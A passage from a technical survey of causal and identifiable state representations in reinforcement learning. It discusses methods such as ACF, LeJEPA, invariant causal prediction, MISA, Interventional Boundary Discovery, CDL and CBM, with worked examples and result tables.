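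The test confirms that training can come close to the solution in the theorem when the assumptions hold. It is weaker evidence about images. IFactor's scores for matching groups were lower on the cartpole images, between 0.79 and 0.93. The theorem does not cover images outside the training data, such as those with new backgrounds.

### Variables that actions change separately

*From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2026) aims to recover each controllable variable separately. Its example is a desk lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. The lamp may occasionally change on its own, so the agent compares what happens after it flips a switch with what happens when it does nothing.

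Let $a_0$ be the action of doing nothing, and suppose action $a$ affects only variable $j$. Then

$$\ln\frac{P(o'\mid o,a)}{P(o'\mid o,a_0)}=\ln\frac{P(s'_j\mid s,a)}{P(s'_j\mid s,a_0)}.$$

The probabilities of the variables that $a$ does not affect are the same in the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. The factor that describes how the unknown image function stretches the latent space also cancels. The ratio for the power switch therefore depends only on whether the lamp is on. A latent variable that mixed power with colour could not determine the ratio on its own.

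Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF) scores each latent variable's change separately and adds up the scores. It trains classifiers on these sums to distinguish each action's effect from the effect of doing nothing. An inverse model and a contrastive forward loss preserve the information needed to predict the effects of actions, but those two losses alone would allow the latent variables to be rotated.

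Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that ACF recovers every variable, up to order and invertible re-coding, under these conditions:

- the image function is smooth and invertible, and the state space is connected;
- for every variable, some action changes it in a way that differs sufficiently from its natural course;
- the learned scores match the true dynamics;
- in the learned model, the difference between an action and doing nothing depends on at most one latent variable.

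The last condition describes the solution that training finds. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues only conjecture that the classifiers lead training to such a solution. Their reasoning is that each classifier does better if it relies on a different latent variable. The dimmer that always changes two lamps together would still be a problem.

ACF was tested against three other methods on images of four small environments. GCL is a general contrastive method, DMS is an autoencoder that penalises the number of arrows, and the Markov method uses the inverse and forward losses without separating variables. The table gives the average $R^2$ between each true variable and its matching latent variable, corrected for natural correlations between the true variables.

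| Environment | ACF | GCL | DMS | Markov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid2D | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.632 | 0.521 |
| FourRooms | 0.792 | 0.151 | 0.000 | 0.081 |
| Taxi | 0.635 | 0.532 | 0.215 | 0.281 |
| DoorKey | 0.494 | 0.402 | 0.220 | 0.128 |

ACF's clearest advantage was in FourRooms, where the variable that an action affects depends on which way the agent is facing. In Taxi and DoorKey, its confidence interval overlaps with GCL's. ACF also had the most severe single case of mixing of any method in DoorKey, with a score of 0.709 between a latent variable and a true variable it should not contain. DoorKey breaks the assumptions, because the door's position varies between episodes and no action can change it. The comparison with doing nothing, which the proof relies on, contributed little there. When Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues removed it in their ablation, the DoorKey score fell only from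 0.565 to 0.508, within the margin of error, whereas removing the forward loss reduced the score to 0.199.

In Taxi, planning worked better with models built on ACF's variables than with models built on the other learned variables, but worse than with models built on variables chosen by an expert. None of the tests included visual distractors. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that delayed effects, occlusion and irrelevant variation would require further assumptions.

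### Recovery up to a rotation without a decoder

LeJEPA trains an encoder without reconstructing images. It brings the encodings of successive images close together and, like CF-JEPA, uses SIGReg to keep their distribution close to an evenly spread Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues prove that this recovers the latent state up to an orthogonal map when the true variables are independent Gaussians that evolve as

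$$s_{t+1}=\rho\,s_t+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon_t,\qquad 0<\rho<1,$$

with independent Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_t$.

The proof compares the correlation between successive steps for different functions of the state. This correlation is $\rho$ for a linear function, $\rho^2$ for a purely quadratic one and $\rho^3$ for a purely cubic one. With $\rho=0.9$ these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore moves successive encodings further apart, so the best encoder is linear, and the Gaussian constraint makes it orthogonal. The encoder can still rotate the variables because they all have the same $\rho$.

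Klindt and colleagues also prove the converse that, among worlds with independent variables, unchanging distributions and additive noise, only Gaussian variables guarantee linear recovery. In synthetic tests that met the assumptions, LeJEPA recovered up to 2,048 variables with an $R^2$ above 0.999. On images of the two-jointed Reacher arm, it reached an $R^2$ of 0.95 when the researchers drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process. When the angles came from the movements of a trained agent, the true angles never explained more than half of the variation in the encoding. Both tests used the same kind of arm and images, so goal-directed behaviour can undermine recovery by itself. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk.

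The theorem applies to distractors as it does to any other variable, so a perfect LeJEPA encoder encodes the background as accurately as the arm. If the encoder has fewer dimensions than the world, it keeps only part of the state, and Klindt and colleagues do not establish which part. When variables change at different rates, the loss favours encoding the slowest, which could easily be the background.

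### Recovering what actions do

LeJEPA's theorem does not cover the effects of actions. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, study a world with

$$s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t+\xi_t,$$

where states and actions are jointly Gaussian, $\xi_t$ is noise and the image is any invertible function of the state. A predictor receives the present encoding and the action and has to predict the next encoding.

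To recover the state, they need a condition on the predictable part of the next state, $As_t+Ba_t$. Let $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ be its variances in the most and least predictable directions, as shares of the total variance of 1. The encoder recovers the state up to an orthogonal map if

$$\lambda_{\min}>\lambda_{\max}^2.$$

The condition uses a square because the square limits how predictable a nonlinear function of the state can be. Suppose a slow background is 95 per cent predictable and the arm is 80 per cent predictable. Since $0.95^2\approx0.90$ exceeds 0.80, the theorem does not rule out an encoder that replaces the arm with a nonlinear function of the background. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in the experiments the error changed smoothly across this boundary.

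Recovering the dynamics requires a separate condition, that the actions still vary in every direction once the state is known. A deterministic policy $a_t=Ks_t$ fails it, because the recordings then show only

$$s_{t+1}=(A+BK)s_t+\xi_t.$$

A single variable with $A=0.5$, $B=1$ and $K=0.3$ has an average next state of $0.8s$. Models with $A=0.8$, $B=0$ and with $A=0.2$, $B=2$ fit the recordings equally well. At $s=1$, all three predict 0.8 for the recorded action of 0.3, but for an action of 1 they predict 1.5, 0.8 and 2.2. Even if the encoder has recovered the state perfectly, the recordings therefore don't determine what a planner's actions would do.

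A little random exploration satisfies the condition in theory, but the resulting predictor can still be inaccurate for actions unlike the recorded ones. If the policy's random part has standard deviation $\sigma$, Zhang and colleagues construct a predictor whose squared error on varied actions is $1/\sigma^2$ times its error on the recorded ones, or 100 times at $\sigma=0.1$. They confirmed the trend with four nonlinear image functions. Without exploration, predictions were accurate for the recorded actions and poor for others, and plans ended far from where the model predicted. More varied actions reduced both errors but hardly changed the quality of the encoder. The theory does not yet cover nonlinear dynamics, hidden state or limited data.

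### From a rotation to single variables

DSReg finds the right rotation by minimizing the number of links between latent variables and the parts of the observation they affect. Zheng and colleagues call the parts a variable affects its footprint. Suppose the arm affects 100 pixels and the lamp affects 50 others, for a total of 150 links. After a 45-degree rotation, both latent variables affect all 150 pixels, so there are 300 links.

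Zheng and colleagues prove that the method recovers every variable, up to order and sign, under three assumptions. The encoder must already be correct up to an orthogonal map, no two variables may affect exactly the same set of pixels, and the effects of different variables on a pixel must not cancel systematically. These sets of pixels may overlap or lie inside one another, so the method can separate a lamp that lights the whole scene from an arm that affects a small part of it.

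The condition is demanding for raw images because a variable's footprint includes every pixel it affects in any state. Two objects that can each move anywhere in the frame therefore have the same footprint, as do the horizontal and vertical positions of one such object. The theorem cannot separate these variables when applied to raw pixels, though other image features might make them separable.

DSReg fits local linear regressions from the encoding to the observations and chooses the rotation that makes their coefficients sparse. It needs no decoder and works on an already trained encoder. In synthetic tests with distinct footprints, it recovered the individual variables almost perfectly, while LeJEPA alone left them mixed. When two variables had identical footprints, it recovered the pair but could not separate them, as the theory predicts. On two sets of rendered scenes, it matched a rotation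 fitted with the true labels. Zheng and colleagues have not tested it on a physical robot.

DSReg doesn't determine which variables are distractors. But the tests for control and reward relevance apply to single variables, so one could run them on its output and drop the variables that fail.

### Does identifiability require reconstruction?

Learning latent states without reconstruction does not always make them unidentifiable, as LeJEPA's theorem shows. Liu and colleagues claim that it does, because the function that generates the observations is then no longer invertible. But whether an image determines the state depends on the world and the camera, and training without a decoder doesn't change that. ACF and ACDF also have no decoder, and ACDF, the repaired version of AC-State, provably recovers a finite endogenous state with deterministic transitions. PCL, a baseline in Liu and colleagues'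 own synthetic test, is a contrastive method that identifies independent sources from their behaviour over time.

Their criticism does apply when reconstruction is replaced by a task that an encoder can solve without recording the whole state, such as predicting only rewards or picking out the true next image. Reconstruction makes the model keep what is visible, but the arm and the lamp show that it doesn't separate the variables. To separate them, IFactor's proof relies on the actions, the rewards and the restrictions on how the groups evolve.

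## Removing spurious features by comparing environments or randomising actions

IFactor's theorem covers only images like those in the training data. On other images, an accurate state description can fail because it relies on a spurious feature. A spurious feature predicts reward or the best action during training but not in other conditions. It does so either because it shares a cause with them or because of how the training policy behaves. It is harder to remove than an ordinary distractor because an agent that ignores it can do worse in training.

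### A background that matches the goal

Suppose a sign at the start of a corridor points left or right. The environment places the goal on that side in 80 per cent of episodes. It then sets the background to blue or orange. In training, the colour matches the goal's side (blue for left, orange for right) in 90 per cent of episodes. In the test environment, it matches in only 10 per cent.

An agent that follows the sign succeeds 80 per cent of the time in both environments, while one that follows the colour succeeds 90 per cent of the time in training but only 10 per cent in the test. Even if the agent sees both, the best policy in training is always to follow the colour, because when the two disagree there, the odds are 9 to 4 that the colour is right. More data of the same kind wouldn't change this.

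### Keeping what predicts equally well everywhere

Invariant causal prediction uses several training environments to find the causes of a target variable $Y$. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) observe that the distribution of $Y$ given all its direct causes stays the same when something changes the other variables, as long as nothing interferes with $Y$ itself. Their procedure tests every subset of the candidate variables and accepts a subset if the distribution of $Y$ given that subset is the same in every environment. It returns only the variables that appear in every accepted subset.

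In the corridor, let the training data come from two equally large environments, A and B. The colour matches the goal in 95 per cent of episodes in A and 85 per cent in B. The sign points left half the time in A and 70 per cent of the time in B. The probability that the goal is on the left is then:

| What the predictor knows | A | B | Same in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 50% | 62% | no |
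| background is blue | 95% | 90% | no |
| sign points left | 80% | 80% | yes |
| sign points left and background is blue | 98.7% | 95.8% | no |

Only the sign passes, so the procedure returns the sign. If the sign had pointed left half the time in B as well, the goal would have been on the left half the time in both environments. The empty set would then have passed too, and because it has no variable in common with the set containing the sign, the procedure would have returned no variables.

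Peters and colleagues prove that if each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, the returned set contains only true causes with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This guarantee suits a scientist who wants to avoid false claims, but it doesn't limit how many causes the procedure misses, and an agent that misses a cause may lack information it needs to act.

### Causal ancestors of the reward

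*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) applies the procedure to a family of environments with the same latent states, dynamics and rewards but different observations. As in the exogenous block MDP, each observation can come from only one latent state.

Zhang and colleagues' linear algorithm works back from the reward, like the search for an action-sufficient representation, but uses invariant causal prediction to find the causes at each step. In cartpole, the position and angle are enough to predict the reward, but predicting the return also requires their velocities. Grouping states by the causal ancestors of the reward that the algorithm finds is again a bisimulation. Zhang and colleagues prove that this grouping holds in every environment of the family, including unseen ones, if the environments differ only in variables that are not ancestors of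 the reward.

That condition conflicts with the search, which requires the reward distribution to vary between environments. If the environments differ only outside the ancestors, and the agent starts and behaves the same way in each, rewards have the same distribution everywhere, so the empty set passes and the search ends immediately. Different starting positions or policies could supply the missing variation without changing the dynamics.

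In their linear experiment, Zhang and colleagues instead changed the noise in all three variables across three environments:

$$x_1'=x_1+\epsilon_1,\qquad x_2'=x_2+\epsilon_2,\qquad x_3'=x_2+\epsilon_3.$$

The algorithm kept $x_1$ and $x_2$. When the researchers then set $x_3$ to new values, a predictor that used only those two variables was unaffected. A least-squares predictor that used all three gave $x_3$ some weight, and its error grew with the size of the change. For example, a weight of 0.01 causes an error of 10 if $x_3$ is set to 1,000.

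The search is practical only for short lists of variables, because $k$ variables have $2^k$ subsets. Twenty variables have about a million subsets, and fifty have about $10^{15}$. The algorithm also assumes linear relationships, so it can't work directly on images.

### A shared encoder for images

For images, Zhang and colleagues train two encoders. One, $\phi$, is the same for all environments and feeds a shared dynamics model and a reward predictor. The other, $\psi$, has a separate version for each environment, with its own dynamics. A decoder combines the predictions of both to reconstruct the next image. The shared part of the model minimises

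$$J_D+\alpha_R J_R-\alpha_C H\big(C(\phi(o))\big),$$

where $J_D$ and $J_R$ are the errors in the predicted image and reward. A classifier $C$ tries to identify the environment from the shared encoding, and $H$ is the entropy of its answer. With two environments, the entropy is highest, at $\ln2\approx0.69$, when the classifier can only guess. The method is called MISA, for model-irrelevance state abstraction.

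The classifier detects differences between environments, which need not be spurious. If the agent runs faster in one environment, its speed helps identify that environment, and the penalty discourages the encoder from storing speed. A misleading feature that behaves the same way in every training environment incurs no penalty.

Zhang and colleagues tested MISA in three ways, with ten random seeds each:

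- On Cheetah Run, they trained on two background colours and measured prediction errors on two others. MISA had lower errors than an ordinary model trained on the combined data, and than MISA trained on a single environment.
- They trained a policy to imitate an expert from two camera angles and tested it from a third. The error in predicting the expert's actions rose for every method, but considerably more slowly for MISA.
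- On cartpole swing-up, the agent received the state as numbers, along with a spurious copy of one of them. The copy was multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 in the test. The true number had some noise added and the copy had none, which made the copy more attractive. MISA's return fell much less in the test than that of Soft Actor-Critic trained on the combined data.

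In the cartpole test, a linear policy that gives weight $a$ to the true number and $b$ to the copy has a total response of $a+b$ in one training environment and $a+2b$ in the other. These are equal only if $b=0$, so a linear policy must ignore the copy to respond the same way in both environments. But the agent also received a label for the environment, so a more flexible policy could learn to halve the copy in the second environment. It would not have learned how to adjust the copy in the third.

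### Too few environments, or too similar

Invariant causal prediction identifies no causes from a single environment. Peters and colleagues show that adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes it identifies. How much the set grows depends on how the environments differ. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a variable that is constant in every training environment. A state description that includes this variable fits the training data as well as one that omits it, but fails when the variable changes.

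Smaller differences also take more data to detect. In the corridor, the gap between match rates of 95 and 85 per cent reaches twice its standard error after about 70 episodes per environment. If the rates were 91 and 89 per cent, this would take about 1,800 episodes per environment. If they were equal, no amount of data would show that the colour is spurious.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids testing subsets. It looks for features $\phi$ such that the same linear predictor $w$ is the best one in every environment:

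$$\min_{\phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w^\top\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w^\top\phi)\ \text{ for every }e,$$

where $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. The constraint is impractical to enforce, so IRM replaces it with a penalty.

The weight of this penalty is hard to choose. One common version of the penalty is the square of the rate at which each environment's loss changes when the predictor is rescaled. In the corridor, a predictor that gives 90 per cent probability to the side indicated by the colour has an average log loss of 0.33, and one that gives 80 per cent to the sign's side has a loss of 0.50. With match rates of 95 and 85 per cent, the colour predictor's average penalty is only 0.012, so the weight has to exceed about 15 for the sign predictor to be preferable. With rates of 91 and 89 per cent, it has to exceed about 360. But if the weight is very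 large, chance differences between environments count heavily, and the best option may be to predict nothing.

Invariance penalties may therefore do no better than ordinary training. On Cheetah Run, Zhang and colleagues found that IRM's error started much higher than the other methods' and fell very slowly, and they called IRM "very brittle to tune". On cartpole, MISA lost much less return in the test than IRM. This direct evidence is limited because Zhang and colleagues were comparing IRM with their own method and used only two training environments. The results show that IRM can be hard to use, but not how it compares with well-tuned ordinary training.

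Another approach keeps the differences between environments instead of discarding them. In *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) store these differences, such as a game's background colour, in a separate factor. They prove that this factor is identifiable if state transitions are linear and additive and the other latent variables are already known.

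### Correlations that the policy creates

An agent can also create a spurious correlation itself. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. In their Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to walk to the goal of the same colour. The reward is +1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. The agent can remember the signal, but once it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it can tell from its location which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal without losing reward.

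The habit fails when the agent leaves its usual path. Under the trained policy, arriving at the green goal always earns 1. If someone placed the agent there at random, the reward would be 1 or −1 depending on the signal. When Suau and colleagues added ice that made the agent slip from one path to the other, agents trained with PPO could no longer choose the correct goal.

PPO learns only from its current policy's experience, while DQN also learns from stored experience of earlier policies. DQN performed optimally with and without the ice when it stored 100,000 steps, but deteriorated when it stored only 10,000. Replacing 20 per cent of PPO's actions with random ones also prevented the failure in the T-Maze. The same change was not enough in Key2Door, where the agent had to collect a key before reaching a door. It always started near the key in training, but near the door in the test episodes.

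Suau and colleagues list timers, body postures and sequences of past actions as other features that can stand in for the state in this way. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes policy confounding from the confounding previously studied in imitation learning, where the agent doesn't help create the correlation. A policy that reacts to a television while going around a box, as in the earlier inverse-model example, creates a similar problem.

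### Testing variables with random actions

If the question is only what the agent controls, it can intervene by choosing its actions at random. *Discovering What You Can Control* (March 2026) turns this into a procedure called Interventional Boundary Discovery, or IBD. Liu and colleagues count an observed variable $o^{(i)}$ as controllable if, for some action $u$ and some delay $h\ge1$,

$$P\big(o^{(i)}_{t+h}\mid\mathrm{do}(a_t=u)\big)\ne P\big(o^{(i)}_{t+h}\big).$$

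The notation $\mathrm{do}(a_t=u)$ means that the experimenter sets the action to $u$, regardless of what would normally influence it. The definition allows a delay of any length, so it includes effects that appear only many steps later.

Their example shows why this differs from measuring correlation. A hidden cause $C$ influences both the action $a$ and a distractor $d$, while the action influences a state variable $s'$:

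$$a=C+\xi,\qquad d=C+\varepsilon,\qquad s'=\beta a+\eta.$$

Suppose $C$, $\xi$, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are Gaussian with standard deviations 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 2, and $\beta=1$. The distractor then has 0.51 nats of mutual information with the action and the state variable has 0.14, so a filter that ranks variables by mutual information ranks the distractor higher. If the experimenter chooses the action, $C$ no longer affects it, and raising the action from 0 to 1 raises the average of $s'$ by 1 and leaves $d$ unchanged.

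IBD records 80 trajectories of 200 steps with a simple probing policy and another 80 with uniformly random actions, for a total of 32,000 steps. For each variable, it calculates the average absolute change over 1, 5 and 10 steps and tests whether this differs between the two sets of trajectories. It corrects for the number of tests to limit the expected share of false discoveries to 5 per cent, then keeps the variables that still show a difference and hides the rest from the agent.

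### Results with up to 100 distractors

Liu and colleagues added distractors to the true state variables of six Control Suite tasks. Some varied independently, some were similar to real state variables in scale and rhythm, and others drifted over the episode in a way that resembled the reward. A Soft Actor-Critic agent then trained for 300,000 steps on the selected variables. The table shows average returns over five seeds.

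| Task and number of distractors | All variables | Mutual-information filter | IBD | True state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk, 50 | 902 | 129 | 792 | 785 |
| Walker Walk, 100 | 414 | 87 | 842 | 785 |
| Cheetah Run, 50 | 113 | 38 | 479 | 472 |
| Cheetah Run, 100 | 63 | 33 | 436 | 472 |
| Reacher Hard, 50 | 12 | 12 | 929 | 925 |
| Reacher Hard, 100 | 8 | 13 | 907 | 925 |
| Cartpole Swingup, 50 | 725 | 78 | 834 | 821 |
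| Finger Spin, 50 | 365 | 1 | 587 | 775 |
| Hopper Hop, 50 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The filter performed poorly even though Liu and colleagues gave it the number of variables to keep. They report that IBD matched the return from the true state in 11 of 12 settings, but this count includes Hopper Hop, which no agent learned. On Walker Walk, 50 distractors did no harm even without filtering. The harm depended on the number of distractors relative to the number of true variables, which is 24 for the walker and only six for the reacher.

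Liu and colleagues also tested an inverse model that predicts the action from observations three steps apart. On Reacher Hard with 50 distractors, two of the six variables it selected were distractors, and the return was 28. They attribute the low return to these distractors. But because the filter could keep only six variables, it must also have left out two true ones, and that omission may have lowered the return more.

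These distractors share no hidden cause with the actions, so Liu and colleagues ran another test with a hidden process that could influence the actions, 12 additional distractors, or both. They measured each selection with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect selection and combines the share of selected variables that are correct with the share of correct variables that are selected.

| Method | No influence | Actions only | Distractors only | Both |
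|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBD | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| Inverse model | 0.870 | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.733 |
| Mutual-information filter | 0.919 | 0.724 | 0.919 | 0.403 |

With both influences, the mutual-information filter kept an average of 8.5 of the 12 confounded distractors. Part of the drop in its score has another cause, because the score had already fallen to 0.724 when the hidden process disturbed only the actions. Its score of 0.919 with neither influence is hard to reconcile with its poor returns in the main experiment, unless the few variables it missed were essential or the recordings differed. Liu and colleagues did not train any policies in this test.

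IBD detected variables even when the action accounted for only about 5 per cent of their variation. Its standard statistic can miss a variable if the action changes the variable's average level but not its movement from step to step. When Liu and colleagues added six such variables to Reacher Hard, IBD found none with the standard statistic alone, but all six when they also compared averages.

IBD requires random actions, which could be dangerous on a real robot. It also needs a list of variables. If it were applied to raw pixels, it would keep every pixel that the robot's arm can cover, along with whatever the television shows there when the arm is elsewhere. Liu and colleagues suggest applying it to the features of a learned encoder, but IBD could then separate the arm from the television only if the encoder had already done so.

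### What control can and cannot separate

Whether a test for control removes a spurious feature depends on whether the agent's actions change it.

| Spurious feature | Does the agent change it? | Effect of keeping only controllable variables | What comparing environments needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor that shares a hidden cause with the actions | no | removes it | the correlation must vary |
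| Background colour in the corridor | no | removes it, and the sign as well | the match rate must vary |
| Scaled copy of a cartpole variable | yes | leaves it | the scale must vary |
| Location in the T-Maze, as a substitute for the signal | yes | leaves it and removes the signal | the paths must vary |

In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, every true state variable is controllable, so discarding the rest does no harm. In the corridor, the agent controls neither the sign nor the colour, so IBD would hide both. The agent would then succeed only half the time if the goal were equally often on either side.

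Adding a test for reward relevance brings back the sign but also the colour, because both give information about where the goal is. A well-fitted Denoised MDP also keeps the colour, for the same reason it keeps a traffic light.

In the T-Maze, the location is a true cause of the reward, and the mistake is to drop the signal. IFactor's test for reward relevance would drop it if the data came only from the trained policy, because the signal adds no information about the reward once the location is known. Data from random walks would show that the signal matters, because the agent would reach each goal after either signal.

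## One state description for many tasks or one for each reward

An agent can learn which variables it controls before it has a task. It has to observe the reward to learn which variables affect it, and has to repeat the search whenever the reward changes. A state description based on control can therefore serve many tasks, while one based on reward is usually smaller but suits fewer tasks.

A household robot might have ten state variables. It controls six of them: its gripper, a drawer, a door, a lamp, a fan and a cup. It can't control whether the mains power is on or whether someone has left a box in front of the drawer, but the lamp and fan work only with the power on, and the drawer opens only when no box is in the way. The last two, a wall clock and the weather outside, affect none of the others.

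A description based on control keeps eight variables, because the robot needs to know about the power and the box to predict the results of its actions. A description for opening the drawer needs only three variables: the gripper, the drawer and the box. If each variable has five possible values, eight variables have 390,625 combinations and three have 125.

| Task | Variables needed | Kept by the description based on control | Kept by the description learned for the drawer |
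|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | gripper, drawer, box | all three | all three |
| Switch on the lamp | gripper, lamp, power | all three | gripper |
| Open the door at one o'clock | gripper, door, clock | gripper, door | gripper |

### Causal Dynamics Learning

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, propose a description based on control. Their method, CDL, works with a list of state variables and a learned graph of how they affect one another. It sorts the variables into three sets. The controllable variables $c$ are those that the action can eventually change. The set $m$ contains the variables that the action cannot change but that affect $c$, directly or through others. The remaining variables, $i$, do neither. The transitions then split into

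$$P(c',m',i'\mid c,m,i,a)=P(c'\mid c,m,a)\,P(m'\mid m)\,P(i'\mid m,i).$$

CDL keeps $c$ and $m$ and drops $i$. The kept variables correspond to the endogenous state that AC-State tries to recover from images. Their future values don't depend on $i$, so if the reward is a function of $c$, $m$ and the action, the best action depends only on $c$ and $m$. Wang and colleagues call tasks with such rewards "actively-accomplishable". $c$ and $m$ are also enough to choose the best action if $i$ only adds a separate term to the reward, as in a Denoised MDP.

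The door that has to open at one o'clock is based on the CDL paper's example of a task that CDL cannot handle. The paper accepts this limit because a state description that could serve every possible reward would have to keep every variable, and it assumes that rewards depending on $i$ are relatively uncommon.

The graph also helps CDL make predictions in unfamiliar states. CDL predicts each variable only from its own causes, so an unfamiliar time on the clock can't disturb its prediction of the door. In two simulated environments, CDL's predictions stayed about as accurate when the researchers gave unrelated variables values that had not occurred in training. The accuracy of models that predict every variable from all the others fell by 60 to 90 per cent in some of the more complex cases.

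To test transfer, Wang and colleagues used a robot arm at a table with a movable cube, a fixed cube, a cube that drifts at random and three drifting markers that the arm cannot touch. The agent first learned the dynamics from 1.8 million transitions, without rewards from the later tasks. The researchers then froze the dynamics model. For each of three tasks (reaching a position, lifting the cube and stacking it on the fixed one), the agent learned only a reward predictor and used it to plan. CDL learned lifting and stacking faster than all the other methods tested, and its policies also performed best in unseen states. Its advantage was less clear for reaching, which is easier.

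CDL achieved this with an incomplete graph. About 98 per cent of the arrows it found were real, but it found only 61 per cent of the real ones. It missed some of the arrows from the fixed and drifting cubes to the gripper because the gripper seldom touched those cubes. If CDL missed every arrow from an obstacle to the controllable variables, it would drop the obstacle from its state description.

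The three tasks show that one frozen model can serve several rewards, but they don't compare CDL with a state description built for each reward. The other methods either used the full state or learned a graph in a different way.

### A separate reward graph for each task

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) make that comparison in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*. Several of them had worked on CDL. They criticise it for keeping every controllable variable, although many tasks involve only one or two objects, and for dropping uncontrollable variables that the reward depends on, such as a traffic light.

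Their method, Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM), learns one dynamics graph for all tasks in an environment. For each task, it also learns which variables directly affect the reward. It then follows the graph's arrows backwards from those variables and keeps every variable it reaches. For the lamp, it would start with the lamp and add the gripper and the power. For the door at one o'clock, it would start with the door and the clock and add the gripper.

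The resulting set is the action-sufficient representation described earlier, so CBM's contribution is how it obtains the set. When the reward changes, the agent has to learn new reward arrows but can reuse the dynamics. This means that although the policy receives only the smaller set, the shared model has to cover all ten variables, including the clock, even if no task so far has needed it.

Wang and colleagues call this set minimal. It is the smallest set that contains all the causal ancestors of the reward, but bisimulation can merge more states, as it did on the track with two mirror-image ends.

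Small errors in the shared graph can have large effects on the state description. CBM's dynamics model scores many candidate values for the next state and picks the best one, which suits sudden changes such as a gripper touching a block. In an environment with several blocks, this raised the graph's accuracy to 90.5 per cent, from 87.5 per cent with a model that outputs the next value directly. The share of variables correctly kept or dropped rose far more, from 53 to 96 per cent for picking up a block and from 60 to 96 per cent for stacking, probably because one false arrow into a kept variable brings in another variable and all of that variable's ancestors. The researchers supplied the true reward arrows in this test.

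The main experiments covered picking, stacking, a longer task with an L-shaped tool, and two Control Suite tasks, Cheetah and Walker. Wang and colleagues added 20 distractors that responded to the action and 20 that were pure noise. They compared CBM with CDL, TIA, a Denoised MDP, an agent that used all the variables, and an "oracle" that used the true minimal set of variables. Every method trained its policy with Soft Actor-Critic.

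CBM learned at least as fast as CDL, TIA and the Denoised MDP on every task, and nearly as fast as the oracle on picking, Cheetah and Walker. The size of the state description mattered most on the hard tasks. Almost every method soon mastered Walker, but in the tool task, after 40,000 episodes, the agent given all the variables had learned only to grasp the tool.

On the stacking task, only CBM found the minimal set of variables. CDL also kept two blocks that the task didn't involve and the distractors that responded to the action. Replacing all the irrelevant variables with random noise after training lowered CDL's success rates on picking and stacking, while those of CBM and the oracle stayed roughly the same. A state description that includes irrelevant variables can therefore make a policy less robust, even if every variable in it is controllable.

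TIA and the Denoised MDP failed on stacking because they put nearly all the variables in one group. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the methods' assumption that signal and noise evolve independently. The unused blocks don't affect the reward, but they move when the gripper pushes them. This criticism doesn't apply to the fuller form of the Denoised MDP, whose third part could hold the unused blocks. The comparison is indirect, because both methods were designed for images and the researchers replaced their encoders with masks over a list of variables.

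Only the picking and stacking tasks provide evidence that CBM can reuse a pretrained dynamics model across rewards, because it learned the dynamics from scratch for each of the other tasks. The picking and stacking rewards also rise as the gripper approaches the block, which makes it easy to find the variables that affect them. With a rare reward, CBM would be unable to identify those variables until the agent had received some reward. Like CDL, CBM also needs a list of state variables as input, and Wang and colleagues leave images to future work.

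### What each description loses

Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, demonstrates both kinds of loss in 12-by-12-pixel images. Each image has a small light or dark patch in one corner, against a background that changes in a regular way. In the main test, the patch takes a random value at every step, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if its action matches that value. The agent cannot control the patch but needs to know its value to choose correctly.

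Four encoders learned without rewards by predicting future features. One used only the image, another also used the actions, and two added inverse models. A probe then read the patch correctly 51 or 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. An encoder that was also trained to predict rewards retained the patch perfectly. Enlarging the latent state from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised the first encoder's score only from 51 to 56 per cent, so the size of the latent state was not the problem.

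The opposite loss appeared when the agent could switch the patch but the reward did not depend on it. The encoder trained with rewards discarded information about the patch, and the probe was right about 51 per cent of the time. If a second task rewarded the agent for switching the patch, the encoder would have to learn it from scratch. With one encoder that used an inverse model, the probe averaged 67 per cent, but only because one of the three runs succeeded completely.

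Pendharkar reports that reward labels on 2 per cent of the transitions are enough to recover the patch, though the recovery is partial. At that level the probe was right 77 per cent of the time, just above the paper's 75 per cent threshold for retention. An agent acting on the probe's output would earn 0.77 per step, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for seeing the patch clearly.

The random patch is also an extreme case. When its value tended to persist, the encoder that predicted only from the image began to retain it. Such an encoder may therefore retain a traffic light that stays red for half a minute better than it retained the random patch. A method such as *CF-JEPA* would not use the light in planning, because it plans only with the controllable part of its latent state.

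### What the state has to be sufficient for

Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, argues for judging a latent state by its purpose rather than by how much information it preserves. The exact belief state does serve every reward that depends on the hidden variables. It gives the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has observed and done. If the agent also knows the transition, observation and reward functions, it can compute the best action from the belief state without consulting its history.

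But a belief state over all the variables drops none of them, so it is not an abstraction. Any description that merges two states fails for a reward under which the best action differs between them, as in the earlier example of the two rooms with levers.

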